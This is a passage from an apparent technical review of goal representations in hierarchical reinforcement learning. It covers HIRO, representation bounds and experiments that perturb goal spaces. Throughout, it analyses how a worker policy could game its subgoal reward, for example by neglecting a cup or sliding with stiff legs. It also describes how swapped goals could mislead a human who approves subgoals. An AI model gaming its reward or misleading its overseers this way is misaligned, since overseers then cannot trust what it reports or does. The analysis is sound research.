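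The KL limits are strict too. If the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that K assigns to the right state. K can then assign wrong states a total probability of at most about 1 in 78,000 at c = 1, or about 1 in 860 at c = 10. In the example with two outcomes, the codes for the lifted cup and the empty arm are 0.5 units apart, but they would have to be 11.3 apart at c = 1, or 6.8 at c = 10. Meeting the looser limit would mean raising the cup's weight from 0.1 to about 1.35, so an encoder that satisfied the condition could not underweight the cup.

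The divisor of 8 is stricter than necessary. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to convert KL divergence into total variation, and the sharp form of that inequality would allow ε²/2, which is four times as much. However, this would only reduce the required separation at c = 10 from 6.8 to 5.4 units.

### The worker's reward

Claim 2 pays the worker, after each step,

−D(f(s′), g) + log ρ(s′) − log P(s′ | s, a)

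The first term is the ordinary subgoal reward. The second is larger for states that are common under ρ. The third is larger for outcomes that were unlikely given the worker's action, which favours actions with varied results. With the second and third terms included, the worker's best choice is the behaviour whose full distribution of outcomes fits the goal.

Suppose an action sends a robot to the left or right side of a room with equal probability. The sides have the codes −1 and 1, and the goal that represents this action is 0. With the distance term alone, the robot scores higher by going to the middle of the room, whose code is 0. If each side is three times as common under ρ as the middle, the added terms raise the random action's score by log 3 and log 2 relative to going to the middle. The random action then scores higher by −1 + 1.10 + 0.69 = 0.79.

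Both probabilities are usually unknown, so Nachum and colleagues estimate the two terms from the encoder's own forecast. The reward in their algorithm is

−D(f(s′), g) + D(f(s′), φ) + log of the average of exp(−D(f(s̃), φ))

where φ is the forecast from the starting state and the worker's actions, and s̃ runs over randomly drawn stored states. The new state s′ enters this formula only through its code. Two states with the same code, reached from the same start by the same actions, still earn the same reward, so the extra terms offer no protection against aliasing.

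Weighting the last step more heavily has a larger effect in the arm-and-cup example. When the cup had a weight of 0.1 and all ten steps counted equally, the worker earned more reward by leaving the cup on the table. With γ = 0.99 and the last step multiplied by 100, the distance term alone totals −58.2 for leaving the cup and −14.9 for lifting it. Leaving it earns more again only if the encoder gives the cup a weight below about 0.01.

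### The training loss

Claim 4 also leads to a loss for training f and φ, which are separate neural networks. The algorithm works on batches of stored experience:

1. It draws a state sₜ, the c actions that followed, and one of the c states that came after.
2. From sₜ and the actions, φ forecasts a code.
3. One part of the loss pulls the code of the later state towards the forecast.
4. The other part pushes the codes of randomly drawn states away from it.

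For one such example, the loss is the distance between the later state's code and the forecast, plus the logarithm of the average of exp(−D(f(s̃), φ)) over the random states. An encoder that collapses every state to one point has a loss of 0 + log 1, or 0. An encoder that puts the later state exactly on the forecast and nine out of ten random states far away has a loss of about log 0.1, or −2.3. Since training lowers the loss, total collapse is a poor solution.

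This is a contrastive loss, and Nachum and colleagues note that it closely resembles contrastive predictive coding, a 2018 method that trains codes to carry information about the future. Their version also accounts for the agent's actions and measures closeness with the same distance D as the worker's reward. Results got worse when they replaced the distance with a dot product, while several distance-based variants performed about equally well.

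They also checked what information the trained encoder had kept. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to push a small block through a U-shaped corridor, and the reward depended mainly on the block. Altering the block's position in the observation changed the code more than altering the robot's position did, except near the start, where both mattered. This is encouraging for the cup, but the observations came from a policy that had already succeeded at moving the block.

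### Goals as labels

If a goal is only a label for a behaviour, missing the literal goal is harmless as long as the manager can learn what each label produces.

The arm and cup example shows how this can work even with a poor encoder. The reward is again the plain distance reward, with ten equally weighted steps, no discounting and a weight of 0.1 on the cup. If the manager sends the code of the desired state, (5, 0.5), the best worker raises the empty arm. If the manager instead sends (5, 3), which would put the cup at a height of 30, the worker can't get near that state. But leaving the cup now earns −34.0 and lifting it to 5 earns −33.5, so the best worker lifts the cup. A manager that learns from the task return could learn to send this code and lose no return by doing so, although the worker would always finish 2.5 units from the goal it was given.

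With a weight of 0 on the cup, no label makes the arm grip it, because gripping delays the arm by a step and earns no reward. The manager therefore loses a behaviour it needs, and the sub-optimality measures this loss.

The theorems treat f as fixed, but in practice it trains alongside both policies, so the meaning of a label can also change. If an update doubled the encoder's weight on the arm, the label (5, 3) would mean an arm height of 2.5, and the manager would have to relearn its labels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, report that a changing subgoal space severely hinders the manager's exploration. They add a term to the encoder's training that keeps the codes more stable.

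A third kind of harm doesn't affect the return. Suppose a worker steps to 6 whenever its goal is 8, and to 8 whenever its goal is 6. A manager that has learned about the swap earns as much return as it would with an obedient worker. But a person who approves these subgoals before the robot acts, or a program that checks them against a list of forbidden states, would be evaluating the wrong state every time. The bound limits the loss of task return, but not the difference between what a goal appears to mean and what the worker does.

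Even when goals are read literally, reaching one can be defined in different ways. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, compare three common definitions, which reward the agent for every visit to the goal, for being there at an exact time, or for arriving before a deadline. They prove that these definitions can require different policies in the same environment. In their example, an agent can cross a river by a jump that rarely succeeds or by a slow bridge, and the better choice depends on the definition. They also show that doing well under any of the definitions amounts to making future behaviour highly sensitive to the commanded goal. This fits the reading of goals as labels, since a manager needs different labels to produce reliably different behaviour.

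### What the proof assumes and training does not supply

Claim 4 requires the encoder's prediction to be good for every state and every behaviour. Training can only reduce the average error over stored experience, and rare events barely affect that average. Suppose the cup is off the table in one of every 10,000 stored states, and the encoder ignores the cup but is otherwise perfect. When the worker lifts the cup, K gives the outcome a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the divergence is 9.2 nats. The average divergence over all the data is about 0.001 nats, which is below the limit of 0.0012 for c = 10, so the encoder appears to meet the condition while missing the one distinction that the task depends on. This is likely early in training, when the worker hasn't yet learned to lift the cup.

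Minimising the average loss can also lead the representation to encode the wrong features. If the walls have a different colour in each episode, the colour helps to separate the true future from randomly drawn states, even though no action affects the colour. With a hundred equally common colours, encoding the colour lowers the loss by up to log 100, or 4.6 nats. Nachum and colleagues used codes of only two numbers in their experiments, so encoding such a feature could leave too little room for others.

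The theorem holds for any set of behaviours Π, including those that react to what happens on the way. But the algorithm represents each behaviour by the c actions that the worker took, so that φ can take it as input. This limits Π to open-loop behaviours, which are fixed lists of actions carried out without observing the results. If a gripper may knock the cup to the left or to the right, a fixed list of actions cannot adjust to where the cup goes, as a closed-loop policy can. The guarantee therefore compares the hierarchy only with the best manager that chooses all c actions in advance. The trained worker observes every state and may do better than this manager, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

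Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a related loss, which arises when a manager must let each subtask finish before choosing another. In their grid-world example, an agent that commits to its subtasks needs 12 steps on average, while an agent whose manager is trained to reconsider at every step needs 8. Letting the committed manager reconsider during use, without retraining, removes one of the four extra steps, and retraining it removes the other three. The subtasks are the same throughout, so improving the goal space would not remove this loss.

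The proof also assumes a worker that maximises its reward exactly. Suppose c = 1 and the encoder's prediction is perfect, but the worker's expected reward is 0.001 below the best possible. Pinsker's inequality then allows a total variation distance of 0.022, more than twice the value at which the bound becomes vacuous. But the assumption also means that training the worker more strongly does no harm if the encoder meets its condition, whereas it did do harm with the underweighted cup.

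In continuous environments without randomness, which include many physics simulations, the condition fails if ρ is a smooth distribution, because the true next state is a single point and the KL divergence from a point to any smooth prediction is infinite. Even Theorem 1 fits these environments poorly, because two different next states have a total variation distance of 1 however close they are. The theory is better understood as a reason for choosing this loss than as a guarantee about any trained encoder. In benchmark tests, though, the resulting hierarchies often performed nearly as well as one whose goals were the agent's x and y position.

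### Tighter bounds

In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) later improved a standard bound on the error in predicted returns when a model of the environment is slightly wrong. The usual proof adds a new share of misplaced probability at every step, and the total soon exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the model's distribution still overlaps with the true one.

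Their argument carries over to Theorem 1, because the two managers produce chains of states whose step-by-step probabilities differ by at most ε. For c = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, it gives

SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ = 0.99, this lowers the limit from 198 to 99.5 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 it gives 182, which is still below the full possible range of 200. It helps little when the loss must be small, which is when a guarantee would be most useful. To keep the loss below 20, a tenth of the range, ε must be under 0.0011 instead of 0.0010.

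A variant of Lobel and Parr's two-state example shows that no general proof can lower the new limit. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other gives −1 forever. In the first state, one action keeps the agent there, and another, risky action moves it to the second state with probability ε. If every label triggers the risky action, the loss equals the new limit. In most environments an agent can recover after reaching a bad state, so a more useful guarantee would have to make assumptions about recovery.

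### Other conditions for a good goal space

A different approach requires the goal space to preserve less. Theorem 1 requires that the manager can reproduce the effect of every action, including useless ones. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the loss for several classes of options, which are behaviours with their own stopping rules. For one class, the bound is ε_Q/(1 − γ′), where ε_Q bounds the error in the options' values and γ′ is a discount factor. Under this bound, an option that leads to a different state but has the same value adds no loss.

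Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, divide the states into blocks and have the manager plan with a simplified model of moves between them. A move is realizable if some behaviour, from every state where the agent might enter the block, achieves nearly the reward and discounted probability of reaching the next block that the model gives. In one example, the exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another, so a single estimate that suits the first is far too optimistic for the second. An encoder that merged a loaded gripper with an empty one would also fail this test if the next move required the cup, since the move would succeed only with the gripper loaded.

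If the blocks are realizable to within α for rewards and β for discounted probabilities, the manager's plan overstates the return by at most

α/(1 − γ)² + βN/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

where N is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the discount factor of the simplified model. If the model is also optimistic about what the agent can do, the same limit applies to the loss against the best policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, ten blocks, γ̄ = 0.9 and no error in the rewards, the bound becomes empty once β exceeds 0.0001. The quantities that β compares can't exceed about 0.01 on this scale, so the tolerance is again around 1 per cent. The method also needs someone to supply the division into blocks. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) describes STAR, an algorithm that learns such a division by refining it according to which regions the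 agent can reach, with a bound on the loss of the final policy.

Bisimulation metrics base the distance between states on the task reward. Two states are close if the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to states that are also close. As *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) recounts, the distance between two states is never smaller than the difference between their best possible returns. If lifting the cup is worth 20 units of return, the states with and without it must be at least 20 apart, which would stop an encoder from underweighting the cup. But the metric depends on rewards that the agent may not have found yet. While every observed reward is 0, a distance of 0 between all states fits the data perfectly, and the goal space can collapse. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026)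 extends these bounds to tasks without discounting, where γ = 1 and any formula containing 1/(1 − γ) is undefined.

Preserving values is not enough for a worker that has to act, as the goals at 6 and 8 on the number line showed. Hyeon and colleagues instead measure how much information about the right action is in the full goal but missing from its code. They prove that this gap is no larger than the amount by which the worker's prediction error exceeds the lowest achievable error. A designer can therefore reduce the gap by training the goal code together with the worker. In a four-by-four grid with two movable cubes, small enough for exact calculation, codes that kept only the direction of the goal tended to succeed, while a code that kept only the optimal value failed. The proof assumes access to the true distribution of states, goals and best actions, and Hyeon and colleagues acknowledge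 that a limited dataset may widen the gap.

The strongest theoretical guarantee is for a representation that describes each goal by how long it takes to reach. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, encode a goal as the list of its temporal distances from all states, which are shortest-path lengths when there is no randomness. They prove that a policy can act optimally with this list as its only information about the goal, and that the list is unaffected by irrelevant noise in the observations. Their theorem concerns the list as an input to the policy, but temporal distance would also make a good reward for the worker with the cup. The worker starts six steps from the target, one to grip and five to lift. If it raises the empty arm, it is eleven steps away because it has to lower the arm first. The shortcut that earlier removed 90 per cent of the distance would therefore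 nearly double the temporal distance.

A complete list of distances cannot be stored when the number of states is unlimited. Park and colleagues approximate it with a learned code of fixed length, while *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes measuring the distances from a limited set of landmark states. On the number line, a single landmark at 7 gives the goals 6 and 8 the same code, 1. Adding a second landmark at 0 gives them different codes, (1, 6) and (1, 8). In a larger environment, whether a lifted cup and a cup on the table get different codes depends on which states the dataset contains.

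## Experiments that alter a working goal space on purpose

Researchers can test which properties of a goal space matter by changing one thing about a space that already works and training the agent again. Studies from 2019 and 2021 did this with simulated robots, and a few from 2025 and 2026 made similar changes to newer systems. Most report how often the agent completed its task but not how much subgoal reward the worker earned, which limits what they can show about gaming.

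### Giving posture as much weight as position

In HIRO, the manager requests changes in measured variables, and the worker gets more reward the closer the actual change is to the requested one. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (Gehring et al., 2021) tested how much HIRO depends on the units of those variables in AntMaze, a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a goal in a maze. HIRO's goal space for this robot has 15 variables. The manager can request a change of up to 10 units in each of the two floor coordinates, but at most 1 in height, orientation or any joint angle. Because the reward uses unweighted distance, an error in position usually lowers it far more than an error in posture.

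To remove this difference, they divided the error in each variable by the largest change the manager could request in it. The divisors, R, are 10 for each floor coordinate, 0.5 for height, 1 for each of the four orientation numbers, and alternately 0.5 and 0.3 for the eight joint angles.

If every variable were off by its full range, the two floor coordinates would make up 97 per cent of the squared distance in the original units, but only 13 per cent after the division. (The signs in the published formula do not give a distance between the requested and actual changes, which looks like a typing error.)

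Suppose the manager requests a move of 10 units forward with no change in posture. One worker stands still. Another walks 2 units forward and ends the interval with all eight joint angles off by half their range. Their rewards at that point are:

| Worker's behaviour | Reward in HIRO's units | Reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | −10.0 | −1.0 |
| Walks 2 units forward | −8.0 | −1.6 |

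Walking scores better in the original units. After rescaling it scores worse, because the errors in the legs cost more than the progress earns.

With the rescaled reward, the robot reached only the nearest of three test goals, at position (16, 0). The published curves average three random seeds. The paper attributes this result to training without the rescaling in the text, but to training with it in the figure caption. The caption makes more sense, since the paper has just argued that rescaling removes HIRO's built-in preference for movement.

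HIRO therefore seems to have owed part of its success in the maze to units that favoured movement across the floor, which could have happened without anyone intending it. Recording the joint angles in degrees instead of radians would also have shifted the balance towards posture, because a change of 0.5 radians would have counted as about 29.

A preference for movement suits mazes better than it suits other tasks. In their main experiments, Gehring and colleagues trained two-legged robots to control different combinations of five features, including forward position, torso rotation and the position of each foot. The best combination varied between tasks such as jumping hurdles, ducking under bars and balancing a pole.

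The rescaling gives the worker more incentive to game its reward by matching the requested posture while neglecting to move to the requested position. But the only reported result is the fraction of test goals reached, which measures performance on the whole task, not the worker's reward. The worker may equally have earned a low reward, because it now had to control 15 variables that all mattered and may have controlled most of them badly. The robot still walked to the nearest goal, so its workers did not just stand still.

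Guessing the missing reward from the success rate would be unsafe. While pre-training their own robots, Gehring and colleagues found that the training reward poorly predicted the fraction of goals a worker could reach reliably, so they trained a separate network to estimate that fraction.

### Rescaling what the encoder receives

Gehring and colleagues also applied the rescaling to the near-optimal representation method, in which the goal space is a learned code of two numbers. They first restricted the encoder's input to the same 15 variables, which did not hurt performance. They then divided those inputs by R and adjusted the manager's range so that it chose codes between −1 and 1 in each dimension. The agent reached none of the test goals and made no progress during training, again over three seeds.

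This failure is more surprising than HIRO's because an encoder can learn its own weights. It could multiply the floor coordinates by 10 again, so the rescaling does not change which codes it can represent or the theoretical guarantees for them. The difficulty must arise in training, probably because of the starting point. In the original units, position varies by many units across the robot's experience while most joint angles vary by less than one, so even an untrained network produces a code that depends mostly on position. After rescaling, the untrained code is largely a mixture of posture variables, and the worker begins by learning to reach those.

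That account would allow gaming, since a worker could match a code that represents posture without going anywhere, but there are at least two other explanations. The manager's range changed at the same time as the inputs, so useful codes may have fallen outside the new range. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* also found in 2026 that small inputs can harm a network that has no subgoal reward.

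The agents in that study had a single level and learned from recorded data of the same kind of four-legged robot in a large maze. Their reward depended on whether the robot had reached the goal, not on a learned distance. Rescaling the robot's own floor coordinates to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a scale similar to that of its other body readings, cut success from 32.2 to 7.1 per cent. Adding 256 fixed wave-like functions of the same coordinates raised it to 83.9 per cent. The suggested explanation is that the network must be able to distinguish positions easily, but the exact mechanism is still unknown.

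This matters for the failure with the learned encoder, where the rescaling changed a network's inputs. It matters less for HIRO, where Gehring and colleagues describe changing only the reward. The HIRO result is therefore better evidence that the weights inside a subgoal reward affect what a hierarchy can learn.

### Rotation, noise and a useless dimension

Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Policy Learning Is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, imitated the flaws they expected in learned goal spaces. They began with the exact x, y and z coordinates of a target for a simulated robot arm. One task was to move the arm's gripper to the target, and the other was to pick up an object and place it there.

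The experiments compared a one-level agent with a two-level agent, Hierarchical Actor-Critic, which adds a manager. Both used hindsight experience replay, which stores each failed attempt a second time as a successful attempt at whatever state it reached. Both received sparse rewards, which depended only on whether the agent came within a set distance of the goal.

Rotating the coordinates had no effect on either agent, even at 45 degrees, which mixes two of the original axes as thoroughly as possible. This follows from the reward formula, because a rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so exactly the same states count as successes. Gehring's rescaling does change distances, which may be why it did much more damage. These results give little reason to insist that each coordinate of a goal space stand for one property of the world, as designers often want.

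Dwiel and colleagues found that a small amount of random noise slowed learning in the one-level agent but made almost no difference to the two-level one. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in each coordinate, and a goal counted as reached within a distance of 0.1. As they raised the noise to about four times that level, the task eventually became impossible. At the highest level, a typical error across three coordinates is about 0.07, which is most of the allowed distance.

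The last alteration, which looks the most harmless, added a fourth coordinate that was always 0, to imitate a part of a learned code that carries no information. The one-level agent learned as before, but the two-level agent, which had converged after 10 epochs (rounds of training) without the extra coordinate, had not converged after 100 with it. Each combination had 100 trials on the reaching task and 20 on the pick-and-place task.

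The one-level agent gets its goals from the environment, and their fourth coordinate is always 0. In the two-level agent, the manager chooses all four coordinates and has to learn that only values near 0 make sense for the fourth. If it sets the subgoal (x, y, z, w), the worker can move the arm to the right position but can't change its own fourth coordinate from 0, so its distance to the subgoal is always at least |w|.

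The extra coordinate adds w² to every state's squared distance to the goal, so it never moves a wrong state ahead of a right one. It can only shrink the set of states that earn the reward. A worker that puts the gripper exactly where the manager wanted it may therefore earn nothing. Gaming would require a high reward in a wrong state, which the extra coordinate doesn't make any easier to obtain.

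Two further tests fit this account. In the first, Dwiel and colleagues removed the extra coordinate from the goal that the environment gave the manager, but left it in the subgoals that the manager gave the worker. The agent still did not converge in any of the ten trials. In the second, they penalised the manager for unreachable subgoals and added training examples that replaced the manager's chosen subgoal with the state the worker had reached. Hierarchical Actor-Critic had introduced both measures because managers often struggled to choose reachable subgoals, but together they were not enough here.

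These subgoals may not all have been unreachable. The manager could choose values between −0.1 and 0.1 in each coordinate. If that range also applied to the fourth coordinate, a value of 0.08 would still leave the worker a tolerance of √(0.1² − 0.08²), or 0.06, in real space. Many subgoals would then be harder to reach but not impossible. The most plausible explanation is still that the manager chose poor subgoals, but Dwiel and colleagues did not measure this directly or report what share of the subgoals the worker reached.

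Their concern also applies to coordinates that vary. When Gehring and colleagues trained robots on goals with more features, the goals became harder to reach, partly because some combinations of feature values were physically impossible. Each foot could reach only a region shaped roughly like a half moon, but the training goals came from a box around that region, and every added feature brings another mismatch of this kind.

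Some later designs restrict the goals a manager can set. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026) scales every code to the same length so that the manager's choices stay close to the codes the worker trained on. It also bases the worker's reward on reaching a target state rather than on distance between codes.

### Taking away the robot's position

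The rescaling experiment reduced the influence of position on HIRO's reward. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) compared HIRO with and without the robot's true x and y position. In the task, Ant Gather, a four-legged robot gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each bomb it touches. The robot senses its own joints and the distance to the nearest apple and bomb in each of ten directions.

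HIRO performed poorly without the agent's position, and Li and colleagues conclude that access to the true position was critical to its success. They used HIRO's published code, so a faulty reimplementation is a less likely cause. Their explanation is that the manager needs goals that are meaningful for the task. In a navigation task, a change in x and y is a useful instruction, but a change in raw sensor readings often isn't.

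The remaining observations still contained enough information for the task. A single-level policy scored 2.25 on average without position, and HiPPO, the method Li and colleagues proposed, scored 3.84 when its manager chose a new skill every ten steps. HiPPO's manager picks one of six skills by number, and its workers learn from the task reward instead of from closeness to a subgoal. HiPPO therefore did not need a space with meaningful distances.

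If the reward doesn't include position, a worker can earn all of it while standing in the wrong part of the arena. This is the arm-and-cup example with a weight of 0. But this is hard to call gaming, because a manager that can only set goals for joint angles and sensor readings has not given the robot a destination, and the worker may be reaching its assigned goals perfectly.

The comparison also changes more than the reward, because removing position from the observations removes it from the worker's and manager's inputs too. A cleaner test would remove it only from the reward. Li and colleagues report the return but not the subgoal reward, so their result shows that HIRO depended on position but not which part of the hierarchy failed.

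Some recent benchmarks still supply this knowledge by hand. *Transitive RL* (2025) describes versions of standard tasks in which the designer simplifies the goal. In a maze for a simulated humanoid, the full state has 69 numbers, but the goal is only the x and y coordinates. The agent doesn't have to discover that the other 67 don't matter for navigation, so success on these versions is little evidence of whether it could have found a suitable goal space by itself.

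### Corrupting goals in newer systems

An agent can tolerate a very poor goal representation if its reward does not depend on that representation. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* gave one-level agents an exact list of shortest-path distances to each goal and then corrupted it in stages. The strongest level of one kind of corruption kept nearby goals in almost exactly the right order but partly reversed the order of distant goals. Success in the large ant maze fell by only 5 to 6 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

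The most extreme test replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each location in the maze. One of the two algorithms succeeded in 31.9 per cent of attempts with these random codes, 30.0 per cent with the exact distances and 32.2 per cent with a learned code. The random codes still identified each goal, and the agent apparently needed little else. If the reward had been the distance between codes, random numbers would have made neighbouring places look as far apart as opposite ends of the maze. The result shows that a policy can use a goal as a label, but not whether distance between such labels would be a safe reward.

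Damage to the subgoals can be much more serious. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) tested trained agents by adding random noise to their subgoals. In a giant ant maze, success fell from 65 to 33 per cent for HIQL, a two-level agent whose worker receives the subgoal but not the final goal. A new agent that receives both fell only from 78 to 73 per cent. Because the noise was added after training, HIQL's workers failed by following bad subgoals, not by learning to exploit the noise.

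The clearest case for the three-quantity test comes from *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025), which trained a manager and a worker on TextCraft, a simplified text version of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and crafts a target item. A subgoal is a list of items to have in the inventory. A program written by a language model checks the worker's actual inventory for these items, without using a learned distance.

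Lu and colleagues then swapped some of the item names in the subgoals used for training. They kept the same swaps for testing and left the checking program unchanged. Without swaps, the agent crafted the target item in 56 per cent of games. With a quarter of the names swapped, the worker completed 29 per cent of its subgoals and the agent finished 9 per cent of games. With all the names swapped, the figures were 5 and 2 per cent. A similar agent without subgoals finished 28 per cent of games, so it did better than the agents given wrong subgoals.

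Subgoal success and the final result both collapsed, which rules out gaming as the main cause, because gaming would have left subgoal success high. The swapped subgoals probably often named items the worker had no recipe for, and the example games no longer showed how to obtain the requested items. In that respect, the failure resembles the one Dwiel and colleagues found.

A smaller change in the same study comes closer to making gaming possible. Lu and colleagues removed the quantities from the subgoals, so that one item of each listed type was enough. In one of their example games, the agent needs six birch planks to make a trapdoor, which the original subgoal specifies, and each log yields four. Without the number, the worker completes the subgoal after cutting up one log, which leaves it two planks short of a trapdoor. The change deliberately introduces aliasing, because inventories with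 four and six planks count as the same success.

The agent finished clearly fewer games with these vaguer subgoals. Lu and colleagues attribute the decline to weaker guidance, but it would also occur if the worker regularly stopped at four planks. Comparing the worker's subgoal success with the number of planks in its inventory would distinguish between the two explanations.

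## Fixed state goals against learned goals in benchmark comparisons

Published trials compare two main remedies for a poor learned goal space. One is to state subgoals in measured variables, without an encoder, and the other is to train the encoder with an objective that suits the hierarchy. In trials from 2018, measured variables did better wherever the simulator reported the robot's position. Learned goal spaces mostly did better in later trials, but the rules for success also changed.

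### How HIRO sets and rewards goals

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed HIRO to work without an encoder. The manager asks for a change g in the measured state. When the worker moves from state s to state s′, its reward is

r = −|s + g − s′|

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. The target has to stay in place while the robot moves, so the program recalculates the request after every step as g′ = s + g − s′. For example, a robot at position 2 on a line with the request +5 has a target of 7. If it steps to 3, it earns −4 and the request becomes +4.

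For a four-legged robot, the state in this formula consists of the 15 position and posture variables from the rescaling experiments, without speeds. Nachum and colleagues note that location alone would be a more natural goal. They included the other measurements to avoid designing a goal space by hand, although the units still gave location more weight.

### Relabelling old goals

HIRO reuses stored experience to train both levels, which saves simulation time but causes a problem for the manager. For example, early in training the manager might set a goal 5 units east, and the untrained worker might instead move 2 units north, which happens to raise the task reward. The stored record credits this gain to the eastward goal. The record becomes misleading once the worker has learned to follow such goals, because the same goal would then send it east.

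HIRO therefore replaces the old goal before the manager learns from the record:

1. It collects ten candidate goals: the original, the change that actually happened (2 units north) and eight random variations on that change.
2. For each candidate, it calculates which actions the current worker would take in the recorded states.
3. It keeps the candidate whose actions differ least from the recorded ones, measured by the sum of squared differences.

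The selected goal here will probably be close to "2 units north", so the manager learns that going north is rewarded. Because the comparison uses actions rather than the state reached, it is consistent with interpreting goals as labels. If the current worker always walks 2 units when given the goal "4 units north", the record can end up labelled with that goal, and the manager learns what the goal actually produces. Relabelling can help a manager cope with a worker that misses its goals, but it doesn't change the worker's reward.

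### HIRO against a learned goal space

The trials used four tasks with the four-legged ant robot. Ant Gather is the task with apples and bombs. In Ant Maze, the robot has to walk to the far end of a ⊃-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the robot and its target. Walking straight ahead wedges the block in the way, so the robot has to go around and push it aside. In Ant Fall, the robot has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it. In the last three tasks, an attempt succeeds if the robot finishes within 5 units of the target.

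The official code for FeUdal Networks, the closest competing method, was not available, so Nachum and colleagues built its main ideas into HIRO, first one at a time and then together. For the learned goal space, they added a small network to encode the observations and used its output for both the manager's goals and the worker's reward. The scores are for the best policy found in 10 million steps, averaged over ten random seeds. The Ant Gather column gives points, and the other columns give the fraction of successful attempts.

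| Version | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With a learned goal space | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a cosine reward for direction | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With FeUdal-style manager training | 0.41 | 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With all three changes | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The learned goal space performed very poorly on every task. Nachum and colleagues argue that the worker gets useful feedback from its first step when goals are measured positions, but that feedback in a learned space means little until the task reward has trained the encoder. The robot rarely earns much task reward before the worker can walk. They do not suggest that the workers gamed their goals.

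A success rate of 0.0 would be poor evidence of gaming, because a change in manager training alone can produce it. The version with FeUdal-style manager training kept the measured positions and the worker's ordinary distance reward. It only replaced HIRO's relabelling with a rule that assumes the worker roughly follows the manager's goals, yet success in Ant Maze fell from 0.99 to 0.0.

The imitation also differed from the original FeUdal Networks, which learned from game images and had a recurrent manager. In their 2021 work on keeping subgoal codes stable, Li and colleagues ran FeUdal Networks in Ant Maze for 70 million steps, and it never succeeded. They attribute this to training that gave the encoder too little guidance about which features to learn. Their version of the maze also gave a reward only at the goal, which makes learning harder for the manager because it is trained on the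 task reward alone.

### Directions and points

FeUdal Networks sets directional goals. To test this choice, Vezhnevets and colleagues retrained the system with goals that were points in the learned space, adjusted the worker's reward to match and changed nothing else. The agents with point goals still learned to some degree but did significantly worse. The published learning curves average the five best of 100 agents with randomly drawn settings, so they compare each design at close to its best.

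The worker in both versions also earned the game's reward. A worker with a useless subgoal reward could still have learned from the game, so the curves don't separate the effects of the two rewards. When Vezhnevets and colleagues removed the worker's game reward, performance dropped, though less than it did with point goals.

The HIRO trials had the opposite result. Replacing the distance reward with a directional one cut success in Ant Maze from 0.99 to 0.16. HIRO's goals are also changes in state, but its reward depends on how far the robot goes as well as its direction. Leg movements may explain part of the difference. Suppose the manager sets a goal of 10 units forward with no change in posture, and the robot begins a stride that carries it 0.1 units forward while one joint turns by 0.3 radians. The cosine between the movement and the goal is only 0.32, because the joint accounts for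 most of the movement. A robot that keeps its legs stiff and slides forward 0.01 units gets a cosine of 1. The distance reward is more sensible here, at −9.90 for the stride and −9.99 for the slide.

A worker that learned to creep with stiff legs would be gaming its goal, but it would score as badly on the task as a worker that failed to learn any gait. The trials reported only task scores, so their results cannot distinguish the two.

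### The near-optimal objective against five alternatives

Nachum and colleagues compared their near-optimal representation objective with five other goal spaces:

- the robot's true x and y position, which they call the oracle
- codes from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct the observation
- codes from Embed to Control, a method that trains for simple, locally linear changes from one state to the next
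- codes learned end to end from the task reward
- the whole observation, with no encoder

Each method had ten runs of 10 million steps on each task. The tasks included Ant Maze, Ant Push, Ant Fall, two other tasks in which the ant had to push a small block to a target, and an easier maze in which a simple point replaced the ant. Outside the point maze, only the near-optimal objective came close to the oracle, and most of the alternatives made no progress. Nachum and colleagues say the autoencoder failed because it had to reconstruct everything, including joint speeds that vary a lot but matter little.

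HIRO did about as well as the oracle when the observations included the robot's position, so the learned encoder had no clear advantage there. Using the whole observation as the goal also avoids an encoder, but it did much worse. HIRO's goals at least left out the speeds, and the difference in results suggests that fixed goals depend on someone choosing the right variables.

In the image versions, the experimenters removed that choice by setting the robot's x and y coordinates to zero and adding a five-by-five-pixel top-down picture of its surroundings. Each pixel covered an area as wide as the corridor, so the robot's exact location could be inferred only from how the walls spread across neighbouring pixels. HIRO did much worse on these tasks. The near-optimal encoder still produced a two-number code that closely resembled a map of the maze, and the hierarchy using it could still learn.

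These trials therefore support using fixed goals for a robot with a reliable position sensor, and using a trained encoder for one with only a camera. As in Ant Gather without position, the scores don't show whether HIRO's workers received their subgoal reward, so they provide little evidence of gaming.

### Slow features

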